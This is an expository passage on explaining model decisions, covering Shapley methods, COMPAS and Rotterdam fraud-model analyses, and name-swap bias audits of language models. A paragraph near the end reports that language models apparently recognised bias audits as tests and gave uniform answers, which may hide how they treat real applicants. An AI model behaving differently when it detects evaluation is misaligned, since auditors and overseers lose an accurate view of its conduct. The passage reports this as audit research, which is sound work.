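where D is the distance between that case and the person on the known features, adjusted for their scales and correlations. The analyst then copies the missing values from recorded cases, with similar cases counting most. The choice of σ matters. If it is very small, almost all the weight falls on a few cases, and if it is very large, all cases count about equally and the result approaches the interventional value. The inputs still combine the person's own values with someone else's, so, as Mase and colleagues point out, some combinations may never have occurred.

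Frye and colleagues have used two other approaches. In one, which Mase and colleagues describe, a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns a simplified description of the data, and the analyst uses that description to draw values for the missing features. Whether the resulting people are realistic depends on how well the network has learned.

Taufiq and colleagues describe the other approach, in which the analyst trains a second model to estimate the first model's average output from incomplete inputs. The analyst masks some features during training, and the second model learns to predict the original model's output from the rest. If it minimizes squared error, its ideal prediction is exactly the conditional average of that output given the unmasked features. This avoids running the original model on invented people, but the second model must predict well for every possible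 set of missing features. Taufiq and colleagues consider it even harder to train than the original.

All of these methods estimate conditional values, so they can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues propose, can too, but it averages only recorded cases and does not need the model.

Taufiq and colleagues instead keep the interventional formula and limit where it applies. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses

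v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

where Z is the region in which real data occur. In the simplest version, the analyst creates the usual interventional inputs, discards those outside Z and averages the outputs for the rest. Z can be the region where the estimated density of the data exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9%.

In the seven-case example, Z contains the seven real combinations. ManifoldShap discards (1,1,0), so every v(S) is 0, and therefore all three Shapley values are 0.

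Another function from Mase and colleagues' example illustrates a drawback of the restriction. The model is now f = x1 − 2·x2, which ignores x3. The seven cases and the person, (0,0,0), are the same as before.

| Feature | Interventional | Conditional | ManifoldShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.43 | −0.55 | −0.44 |
| x2 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

ManifoldShap is closer to the interventional values for x1 and x2, but it also assigns x3 a nonzero value. When only x3 = 0 is known, discarding (1,1,0) changes the average output from −3/7 to −1/3, so x3 appears to make a difference.

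Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation. Two features had a correlation of 0.85, and the true function was x1. They compared this function with a second one that was identical in a region containing about 99.9% of the data but also depended on x2 outside that region. Both had a test error of 0. They counted how many times in 500 cases each method gave x2 more credit than x1.

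For the true function, the interventional method never did so, ManifoldShap did in 4% of cases, and the conditional method did in more than 30%. For the second function, the interventional method's figure rose from 0 to more than 50%, while ManifoldShap's rose only to about 10%. The comparison treats the true function's interventional values as correct, so the conditional method's 30% counts as error only for someone who wants those values. But the interventional method's increase is a problem for anyone explaining decisions about real people, because the two functions almost never differ for real people.

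A larger Z brings ManifoldShap closer to the interventional values but makes it more sensitive to the model's behaviour where data are sparse. ManifoldShap is also defined only for people inside Z. If Z covers 99.9% of the population, one person in 1,000 has no ManifoldShap values, and people with unusual records may be especially likely to want an explanation.

### The dilemma

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional methods a catch-22, because conditional methods need another model of how the features are related, and interventional methods make the original model extrapolate.

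One example of extrapolation is a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the other two. If an analyst keeps x1 = 2 and x2 = 3 but draws x3 from other cases, x3 will almost never be 6. Lenders' models can have the same problem if they take income, debt and the ratio of debt to income as separate inputs. The analyst can avoid the contradiction by recalculating the ratio whenever income or debt changes, and no longer assigning the ratio its own contribution. This works only when the relationship is exact and known, so it wouldn't work for income and savings, because no formula gives a person's savings from their income.

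Calculating conditional values exactly requires a different distribution for each set of known features, so analysts have to approximate. Gnasso notes that shapr and xplainfi, two software packages for conditional Shapley importance, do not provide confidence intervals known to contain the true value at the stated rate. Even perfect estimates would depend on the population. The malware paper proves that a feature the model never uses can get a positive conditional value in one valid dataset and a negative one in another.

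ManifoldShap does not resolve the dilemma, because it needs a further model to estimate where the data lie, although this is less to estimate than a separate distribution for every set of features. Hooker and Mentch reach a similar conclusion about permutation importance. The alternatives they tested all require either retraining the model or estimating how each feature depends on the others.

Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that intervening on some of a case's features is "inherently misleading" is too strong for a linear model with no interaction terms, or for features whose combinations all occur in the data. Where the objection applies, an analyst with access to the model can inspect the invented inputs and their predictions, and would easily spot a prediction of minus a million dollars. Errors in a distributional explanation can be harder to notice. For example, a mistake in the estimated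 relationship between income and savings may produce contributions that look reasonable.

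## COMPAS and Rotterdam: scores on record versus a model that can be run

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), does not publish the full formula. Journalists and researchers investigating whether the scores are unfair to Black defendants had people's records and scores but could not submit test cases. In Rotterdam, by contrast, journalists obtained a welfare-fraud model and ran it themselves.

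### What the COMPAS records contain

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. The files list each defendant's age, sex, race, prior offences, current charge and COMPAS score, and any new arrest within two years. COMPAS does not use race as an input, and it scores defendants from 1 to 10, labelling 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

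Many of the real inputs are missing from these files. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, compared the records with the company's documentation. The general recidivism score uses the defendant's current age, age at first arrest, and three groups of questionnaire items. The researchers could work out all 4 items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of them are not used to predict risk.

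### Cohort Shapley

*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) proposes a method that suits this situation, called cohort Shapley. The analyst starts with the average prediction for everyone on record, then picks one feature, keeps only the people who are similar to the person under study on that feature, and takes the average again. The change in the average is that feature's credit. The analyst repeats this for each remaining feature, narrowing the group each time, then averages each feature's credit over every possible order of the features.

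Suppose a tool labels all unemployed defendants high-risk and nobody else. The records cover 100 Black defendants, 60 of them unemployed, and 100 white defendants, 40 of them unemployed. A high-risk label counts as 1 and any other as 0. The cohorts for an unemployed Black defendant are as follows.

| Features matched | People in the cohort | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 0.5 |
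| race | 100 | 0.6 |
| employment | 100 | 1 |
| both | 60 | 1 |

The cohort Shapley values are

race: ½(0.6 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.05
employment: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.45

Every number in the table is an average of recorded predictions, so the analyst never has to run the model. No cohort is empty, because the person under study belongs to all of them. Like other conditional Shapley values, these values can give credit to a feature the tool does not use. Race gets some credit because Black defendants here are more likely to be unemployed.

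Cohort Shapley explains one person's prediction, whereas the potential contribution in the college examples explains a disparity across a population. For features such as age, the analyst has to decide how close two people must be to count as similar. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that this is a burden, but they prefer a choice that everyone can see to a second opaque model that makes it automatically.

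### What cohort Shapley found

Mase and colleagues applied the method to 5,278 Broward County defendants, 3,175 of them Black and 2,103 white. They used five features: race, sex, age in three bands, prior arrests in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

In Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, the average credit for race was +0.067 for Black defendants and −0.101 for white defendants. It was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every white one. The credits for all five features add up to a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two groups' rates of predicted reoffending. Race accounts for 17 of those points, prior arrests for 4 and age for 3.

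COMPAS has no race input to change, so these figures show only how much race helps an observer predict the score, even when the observer may already know the banded values of the other four features.

The researchers also studied the errors, subtracting the prediction from the outcome (1 for a new arrest within two years, 0 otherwise). They report an average error of −0.035 for Black defendants and +0.054 for white defendants, which means Black defendants had fewer new arrests than predicted and white defendants had more. These averages can be calculated from the arrests and predictions in each group, without Shapley values.

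However, the two figures are identical to the average credits for race alone in the 2021 paper's tables. In those tables, all five features together put the groups' errors at −0.044 and +0.069 relative to the overall average, so the full gap between the groups is probably about 0.11, not 0.09. Race gets most of the credit for the gap either way.

Being a woman had an average credit of −0.082 in the errors, which means women had far fewer new arrests than their scores implied. ProPublica notes that Northpointe offers a separate test for women but that Broward County did not use it.

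The size of these errors depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. If only scores of 8 or more counted as a prediction of reoffending, both groups would have fewer such predictions, and both averages would rise. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They warn that a missing feature could change the size of an effect or even reverse its sign.

### ProPublica's regression

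ProPublica looked for an effect of race with a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The outcome was a medium or high score, and the features were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and any new arrest within two years. It concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score. In its news story, ProPublica wrote that this test "isolated the effect of race".

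The figure of 45% applies only to one kind of defendant. The coefficient for being Black is 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by e^0.477, or about 1.61. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest, the model gives a probability of 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black, which is 45% higher. For a man under 25 with five prior offences and otherwise the same features, the probability is 75.5% if he is white and 83.3% if he is Black, which is only 10% higher.

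The regression also does not isolate the effect of race on the scores. It compares defendants who look alike in ProPublica's files, which leave out the defendants' answers about work, education and drugs. If those answers differ between Black and white defendants who otherwise look alike, the regression attributes the resulting difference in scores to race.

ProPublica's other main finding was that error rates differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. These differences are real features of the records, but they do not show which inputs caused them.

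*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, argues that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Part of the dispute is about what fairness means. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so such a score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. But among all defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. When the overall rates differ like this, an imperfect tool cannot give a medium or high score the same meaning for both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them.

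### Surrogate models

Researchers who cannot run a model can train a copy of it on its recorded outputs and study the copy. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trained one model to reproduce the COMPAS scores and a second to predict new arrests. Both models add up a separate curve for each feature, so the researchers could compare the two models' curves for race, age and other features. Where the curves for a feature differ, COMPAS may be giving that feature more or less weight than the arrests justify.

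The curves for prior offences were very similar. The copy of COMPAS gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the model of arrests did. It also gave women a higher risk than their arrests justified, in line with the cohort Shapley results.

The method can reveal how a model works from records alone if they include all the model's inputs and those inputs vary enough. Tan and colleagues tested it on a simple score for weapon possession, whose formula gave three features weights of 3, 1 and 1. The copy recovered those weights and gave the other features zero weight. For a Chicago police score, the researchers included eight features that the police said they did not use, and the copy gave them almost no weight.

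The COMPAS copy was much less accurate, with a typical error of about 2 points on the 10-point scale. Switching to a more flexible type of model did not help. Adding 3,000 defendants to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 defendants raised it only to 2.1.

Tan and colleagues suspected that the COMPAS records were missing inputs, and devised a test for this. If COMPAS uses an answer about drug use that also helps predict arrests, and the records omit it, both of their models will tend to make large errors for the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS but close to zero for the other three scores they studied. This is evidence that the COMPAS records lack something important, though the test cannot identify it.

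An analyst can change the race entry in the copy of COMPAS and see the output change. But this is an intervention on the copy, and the real COMPAS has no race entry.

### Subtracting the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues argue that neither ProPublica nor Tan and colleagues could reliably estimate the role of any feature, because so many inputs were missing. For example, if age is correlated with unrecorded answers about work, a model without those answers will use age as a proxy for them. Rudin and colleagues therefore tried to isolate the contribution of age before looking at race.

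Rudin and colleagues worked with the raw score, which COMPAS converts into the 10-point scale. At each age, the lowest raw score should belong to someone whose first arrest was at that age and whose other answers add nothing. The lowest scores at different ages therefore show how much age alone contributes. They found that this contribution falls by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

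Rudin and colleagues subtracted this contribution and trained several models to predict the rest of the score from criminal history and the two ages, with and without race. The typical error of the best model fell from 0.521 without race to 0.506 with it, and the other models improved by similar amounts. They considered these differences small and hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

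A small gain in accuracy does not rule out a difference between groups large enough to matter. Suppose 60% of defendants are Black and 40% are white, and race shifts the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other features. For the error to fall from 0.521 to 0.506, that shift would have to be roughly 0.25 points, which is the same as the effect of four and a half years of age for a young defendant.

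The method also relies on assumptions that outsiders cannot check. It assumes that the inputs contribute separately to the score, and that at most ages the data include someone with the least risky answer to every question, including the 22 questions whose answers the researchers never saw.

The researchers had also found that criminal history seemed to matter surprisingly little, but they had counted criminal charges. Because Northpointe knew the formula, it could point out that COMPAS counts arrests. The researchers repeated the analysis with arrests in Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, and a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear.

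### Why the same records support different accounts

| Analysis | What it explains | Treatment of age | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | Score of 5 or more | Three bands | Odds 61% higher for Black defendants |
| Tan and colleagues | Score from 1 to 10, compared with arrests | Flexible curve | Higher risk for African Americans than arrests justify |
| Rudin and colleagues | Raw score after subtracting age | Three straight segments | At most a weak dependence |
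| Mase and colleagues | Score of 5 or more | Three bands | +0.067 for Black defendants, −0.101 for white |

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Rudin and colleagues ask whether race helps predict the score when age and criminal history are already known. Cohort Shapley also includes orders in which race comes first, and in those orders race gets credit for the whole difference between the groups' averages. Both answers are correct in the unemployment example, where race adds nothing once employment is known but has a cohort Shapley value of 0.05.

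The credit for race also depends on which features the records include, as the credit for gender did in the moving company example. If the records in the unemployment example left out employment, race's value for the same defendant would double from 0.05 to 0.10. COMPAS asks about work, but the Broward County data does not include the answers, and their absence could raise or lower the credit for race.

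Age bands can have a similar effect. In the Broward County data, the median age at assessment was 27 for African Americans and 33 for white defendants, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), an earlier draft of the 2020 paper. ProPublica's middle band runs from 25 to 45, so it groups a 27-year-old with a 33-year-old. Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone makes the younger person's raw score 0.34 points higher. A regression that uses these bands cannot account for this difference and may attribute it to race. But bands cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Tan and colleagues fitted a flexible curve for age and still found a difference by race.

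The 2018 draft also shows that a rule using only age can produce a racial gap in false flags. Predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under wrongly flags African Americans about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, though the gap for COMPAS is larger.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, so the outcome data contain too many reoffenders. This affects comparisons between scores and arrests more than explanations of the scores. A lower arrest rate, for example, would reduce the average of outcome minus prediction for both groups.

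A researcher who could run COMPAS could settle most of these questions by testing it. They could change an answer about work and keep the others fixed to see what that answer contributes, without choosing age bands or guessing at missing inputs.

### Running Rotterdam's fraud model

The city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people a year. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to score recipients and choose whom to investigate for fraud. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model itself, which they had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They also had the city's training data, which covered 12,707 people.

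The model combined 500 decision trees and took 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' judgments of a person's character. The journalists could enter a record, change one characteristic and compare the scores. In this way, they found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

With COMPAS, a difference in scores between Black and white defendants who look alike in the available data may come from a questionnaire answer that nobody outside the company has seen. In Rotterdam, the journalists had all 315 inputs, so when they changed one and kept the other 314 the same, any change in the score had to come from that input. This test showed whether the model used gender, which was one of its inputs, without assuming anything about how gender is related to income, family or work.

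Access to the model also revealed a flaw that would probably not have been visible in records of scores. Caseworkers could write comments about a recipient, but the city's software reduced some of these to a mark for whether a comment existed. A comment that someone showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect on the score as a comment that they showed no such desire. An outsider who had read only the comments would have had no reason to suspect this.

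The journalists still needed data on real people. Ethnicity was not an input, but the model's many inputs about language could act as proxies for it. An analyst needs records that show how language and background are related to know how strongly they do so, and to help avoid impossible inputs.

Running the model also could not show whether a higher score was justified. The city had trained it on recipients it had already investigated, who were not a random sample. If investigators had looked more closely at migrants, they would have found more violations among them, and the model could have learned that pattern. To check this, the city would have to investigate recipients chosen at random and compare the results with the scores.

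### Disputes over access

The person a model has scored often has the strongest interest in running it. The 2018 draft by Rudin and colleagues describes Glenn Rodríguez, a US prisoner who was refused parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not get the decision changed because he could not show that it had affected his score. Anyone able to run COMPAS could have checked this by correcting the entry and recalculating the score. Records of other prisoners' scores would have given only an estimate of the error's effect.

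In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing although the formula was secret. It required a written warning that the company had refused to disclose how it weighs factors or determines scores. The court reasoned that the score was only advisory. But Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who does not know how much a defendant's age counts toward the score will struggle to adjust it for something it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme.

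Northpointe replied to its critics that every agency using its tools already has full access to the inputs and the scoring process. That access lets the agency, but not the defendant, produce an interventional explanation. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2020 that the company was trying to publish its model under a patent, which would protect it from competitors without keeping it secret.

A lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells hiring software, raises the same problem for job applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In May 2025 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In July 2025 she extended the claim to applicants screened with HiredScore,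 a product Workday had bought, and ordered the company to identify the customers who used it.

Those rulings decided who could take part in the case, not whether the software discriminates. Records of applications and rejections could show that older applicants do worse than younger ones with similar qualifications. Finding out which inputs produce the difference is harder, because an applicant sees neither the other applications nor the software's scores. The plaintiffs' experts could change an applicant's graduation year and compare the results, but only if they can run the version of the software that screened the applicants. Fictitious applications sent to employers would test the current version, along with the decisions of the employers' own recruiters.

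## Decisions that vary when the input does not

The Rotterdam model gave a record the same score every time, so the journalists needed only two runs to see how changing an entry affected the score. Many other systems can produce different outputs from the same input. A language model that screens résumés usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can approve a file on one run and reject it on the next. An advertising system can show different ads to two visitors with identical settings.

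Intervention still works when a system's decisions are partly random, but it takes more submissions. Anyone who can submit files can submit the same one many times, count how often the system approves it, and then do the same with one entry changed. Drug trials also compare rates, because patients who take the same drug do not all respond alike. Datta and colleagues define Quantitative Input Influence in terms of the probabilities of outcomes, so it applies to random systems too. Dutta and colleagues recommend a distributional explanation when the analyst has no access to the model, and also when "the decisions are not deterministic given the input features", but only the lack of access rules out intervention.

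### How many queries it takes

Suppose a lender's system approves a file with probability 0.7 when X1 = 1 and 0.5 when X1 = 0. An auditor who submits the file once with each value could see it approved both times, only when X1 = 1, only when X1 = 0, or neither time.

| Result | Probability | Apparent effect of X1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved only with X1 = 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | Helps |
| Same decision both times | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 | None |
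| Approved only with X1 = 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Hurts |

A single pair of queries therefore points the right way only 35% of the time. With n queries each way, the standard error of the difference between the two approval rates is

√(0.7 × 0.3/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = √(0.46/n)

With 184 queries each way, the standard error is 0.05, and the estimate will fall between about 0.10 and 0.30 in 95% of audits. Halving the error takes four times as many queries, so small effects take many more queries to measure. If the real difference were 2 percentage points, the auditor would want a standard error of about half a point, which takes roughly 20,000 queries each way.

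The Shapley formulas stay the same, except that f(x) is now the probability of approval. If half of all applicants have X1 = 1 and no other recorded feature matters, the average probability is 0.6, and X1 contributes +0.1 for every applicant with X1 = 1. This includes applicants the system refused, because the explanation covers the probability of approval, not the individual decision. If the variation in decisions is purely random, a refused applicant with X1 = 0 has a 50% chance of approval after resubmitting the same file, and a 70% chance after changing X1.

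This repetition is unnecessary with System One decision models, a type that appeared in September 2026, because they choose from a fixed set of answers and can return a probability for each. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 12 models, including several of this type, on questions about stereotypes. Some questions did not give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer was "unknown". The commercial model Jev chose it 99.5% of the time, but the probability it gave to the other answers still leaned towards the stereotype. An auditor who compared only the chosen answers would have missed this.

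Reading a probability removes the error from sampling, but the probability can still depend on how the auditor presents the question. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues listed the same answers in a different order, between 0% and 73% of choices changed, depending on the model. An auditor who changes a feature should therefore keep the order fixed, or try every order and average the results.

### Noise and unrecorded factors

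Now suppose the auditor cannot query the lender's system and has only records of 1,000 applications. The lender approved 350 of the 500 applications with X1 = 1 and 250 of the 500 with X1 = 0. From these records, the auditor can calculate both approval rates but cannot tell why applicants with the same X1 got different decisions.

The lender might draw a random number for every file. Or it might read a cover letter that isn't in the records, give it a mark from 1 to 100, and approve the file if the mark is above 30 when X1 = 1 or above 50 when X1 = 0. If all marks are equally common and unrelated to X1, the second system also approves 70% of applicants with X1 = 1 and 50% of those with X1 = 0, so no analysis of the records can tell the two systems apart.

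Submitting each complete file twice would distinguish the system that reads letters from the one that draws random numbers. The first gives the same decision both times. The second gives different decisions on 42% of files with X1 = 1 (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and on 50% of those with X1 = 0. A system that does some of both falls in between. Suppose an applicant with X1 = 1 has a 90% chance of approval with a good letter and a 50% chance with a poor one, and the two kinds of letter are equally common. The approval rate for files with X1 = 1 is still 70%, but the two decisions differ on only 34% of them.

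The distinction matters to a refused applicant. In the system that reads letters, applicants can write a better letter. Each refused applicant with X1 = 0 also either would or would not have received a different decision with X1 = 1, and the 40% of them whose marks were between 31 and 50 would have. In the random system, there is no fact about whether X1 = 1 would have changed a particular applicant's decision.

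Resubmitting a file can only reveal unrecorded factors that belong to the file. If a lender becomes stricter towards the end of the month, the same file will get the same decision twice within a minute but may get a different one three weeks later, even though nothing is random. A system that stores and reuses its answers will look deterministic even if it chose the first answer at random.

Records can still show whether the unexplained variation is linked to a protected attribute. Suppose half of the 500 applicants with X1 = 1 are men and half are women. If the lender approved 70% of each group, the variation could be noise or an unrecorded factor unrelated to gender. If it approved 80% of the men and 60% of the women, noise is very unlikely to explain the gap between groups of this size. Either gender or something associated with it affected the decisions.

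Dutta and colleagues similarly check whether the potential contributions fall short of the whole disparity. Noise unrelated to gender does not cause a shortfall, because once the features are known, the decision gives no further information about gender. A shortfall is therefore evidence of an unrecorded influence linked to gender, but its absence does not show that the system is deterministic.

Noise reduces the total disparity. If X1 is gender and the decision always follows it, the disparity is 1 bit. With approval rates of 70% and 50%, it is only 0.03 bits, although most people would consider a gap of 20 percentage points large.

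### An experiment on Google's ads

Researchers can intervene on a random system even when they know nothing about how it works. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, did this with Google's advertising. Google's settings page let users state their gender, age and language, and the researchers made 12 profiles from two genders, three age bands and two languages. Their program opened 1,200 fresh browsers, gave each a random profile, loaded the BBC's news page ten times in each and collected 32,451 ads. They analyzed the 55 ads that appeared more than 100 times.

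Their measure of influence needs only a table of profiles and outcomes. For feature i it is

χ_i = Σ_a Σ_b | v(a with feature i set to b) − v(a) |

where v(a) is the outcome for profile a, and the sums cover the profiles in the table. The measure compares profiles that differ in one feature and adds up the differences in outcome.

For a single ad, the outcome can be the share of its appearances that went to each profile. One Spanish-language ad appeared only in browsers set to Spanish. If the six Spanish profiles saw it equally often, each had a share of 1/6. Switching a profile's language would then always change its share by 1/6, so the average change over all 12 profiles is also 1/6, or 0.167. This matches the study's reported influence of language on the ad, the highest of any feature on any ad.

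An analyst could calculate χ from ordinary records, but the paper acknowledges that such records may contain no two people who differ in only one feature. The researchers avoided this problem by creating the profiles themselves, which made the study an intervention even though χ is distributional in the sense that it uses only data.

Because the measure adds up absolute differences, chance differences never cancel out. Suppose Google ignored the profiles and showed an ad 100 times. Each profile would get about 8 appearances, give or take 3, and gender would have a measured influence of about 0.033 by chance alone. The study's average for gender was 0.032. All 55 ads appeared more than 100 times, which reduces the effect of chance, but an ad may have appeared repeatedly in the same browser, which increases it. Much of the average influence of gender could be noise, while the 0.167 for the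 Spanish ad clearly is not. Splitting the browsers with the same profile into two groups and comparing them would have measured the noise.

### Swapping names in applications

Tests of language models usually change the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created pairs of job candidates who differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and the other typical of white Americans. They asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real entry-level jobs.

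GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, approved Black-named candidates more often, although for four of them the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points.

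Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo about each candidate once. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that "Temperature 0 is not determinism". If the model's answers varied, some pairs would have received different answers even with the same name on both files. Random variation favours neither name on average, so it does not bias the gap of 2.12 points, but it may explain the different answers in some of the 1,396 pairs.

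In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in models' decisions by submitting identical files two or three times. They gave each fictitious job candidate, borrower or patient six names in turn, each signalling a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, and collected 7,909 decisions from four models.

In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of the same file. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers, even if all are random. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. Normally distributed noise alone would give a ratio of 2.25, so noise explained nearly all of the apparent bias.

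The revised analysis avoids this mistake with a test that shuffles the name labels among the six scores for each profile 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled group averages are at least as far apart as the real ones. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a statistically significant difference between groups after correction for the number of tests, all of them in hiring. In those four, the highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and white men's names had the lowest average each time. The variation between groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times as large as the variation between repeated runs, so a single pair of queries would have given almost no information about the group differences.

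Repeating queries does not make up for testing few names. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide how much to invest in a start-up, changing only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Each model judged each of 216 founder profiles 25 times per pitch, but the profiles used only 36 names, three for each combination of gender and origin. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names. A year later, the difference was zero. This change is highly significant if the 5,400 queries in each round are treated as independent. But it is not significant when names are the unit of analysis, after correction for multiple tests, because a few unusual names could have produced it.

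The effect of an elite university was more consistent: it was positive in all 16 rounds of testing that Facchini compared across several models, though its size changed. GPT-4.1 offered graduates of elite universities €16,950 more in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026, although the prompts and the model's identifier were the same. With Claude Fable 5.1, the effect grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. An auditor who runs all the repeats in one afternoon can measure the noise in the results at that time, but not how much the system will change by the next month.

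A name can also affect individual applicants without putting any group at a disadvantage. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected 982,656 résumé summaries from four models. Swapping the name changed the wording slightly more than running the same file again did. The differences were mainly in how the summaries evaluated applicants, and they did not consistently favour any group. If an analyst's records omit names, an effect like this looks like noise, as the effect of the cover letters did.

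Models may also detect that they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models sets of four applications that were identical except for the names, and asked for a ranking. The models ranked the applications equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Ties in such a test therefore reveal little about how a model treats real applicants, who are never identical.

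The researchers then varied the quality of the applications, balancing it across groups so that it would not distort the comparison. They also had the models rate applications and make yes-or-no decisions one at a time. In 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any group difference they measured in the rankings.

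### What else a name changes

A name swap is an intervention on the name, and its result accurately measures the name's effect. Treating that as the effect of race or gender requires a further assumption, because names differ in other ways. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name can combine signals of ancestry, class and culture. Morla and colleagues checked how the names in their study came across and found that impressions of social class closely followed race. If a model scores a name lower, it may be responding to race, class or how familiar the name is, and their design cannot separate these.

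Comparing several names for each group helps if the names' other associations vary, but not if most of the names for one group also suggest a lower social class. An auditor could choose names that match on perceived class, or state the applicant's background in every file. Stating it would change what the audit tests, though, because a model that uses names as a proxy for class would then have that information directly.

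Another approach is to signal the same group in different ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal problems. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations or, for Black users only, African American dialect. For each request, they measured how much adding the signal changed the model's answer.

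Names from different lists changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit statements, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other signals. The type of signal mattered more than the group. When the researchers used the same type of signal for Black and white users, the correlation was 0.98, but when they signalled the same group in different ways, it averaged 0.66.

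The choice of signal for a user's race can reverse a conclusion about bias. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals made it more likely to give Black users a favourable answer than white users, and others made it less likely. An auditor who tried only names would have found little or no average difference in most comparisons. Repeating the tests with names would have made that result more precise, but could not have shown that a different signal would give a different result.

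A name swap also leaves out most of what differs between real applicants. Morla and colleagues describe their test as an intervention on a "surface proxy for perceived demographics", and they do not claim to measure what would happen if the person's race were different. Someone who had grown up in another group might have gone to a different school, lived in a different area and had different jobs, all of which would appear on the résumé. Even if a model ignores names, these details can act as proxies for race, and the resulting disparity would show up in records of real decisions but not in a test that changes only the name.

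## Decisions in which a person weighs factors nobody recorded

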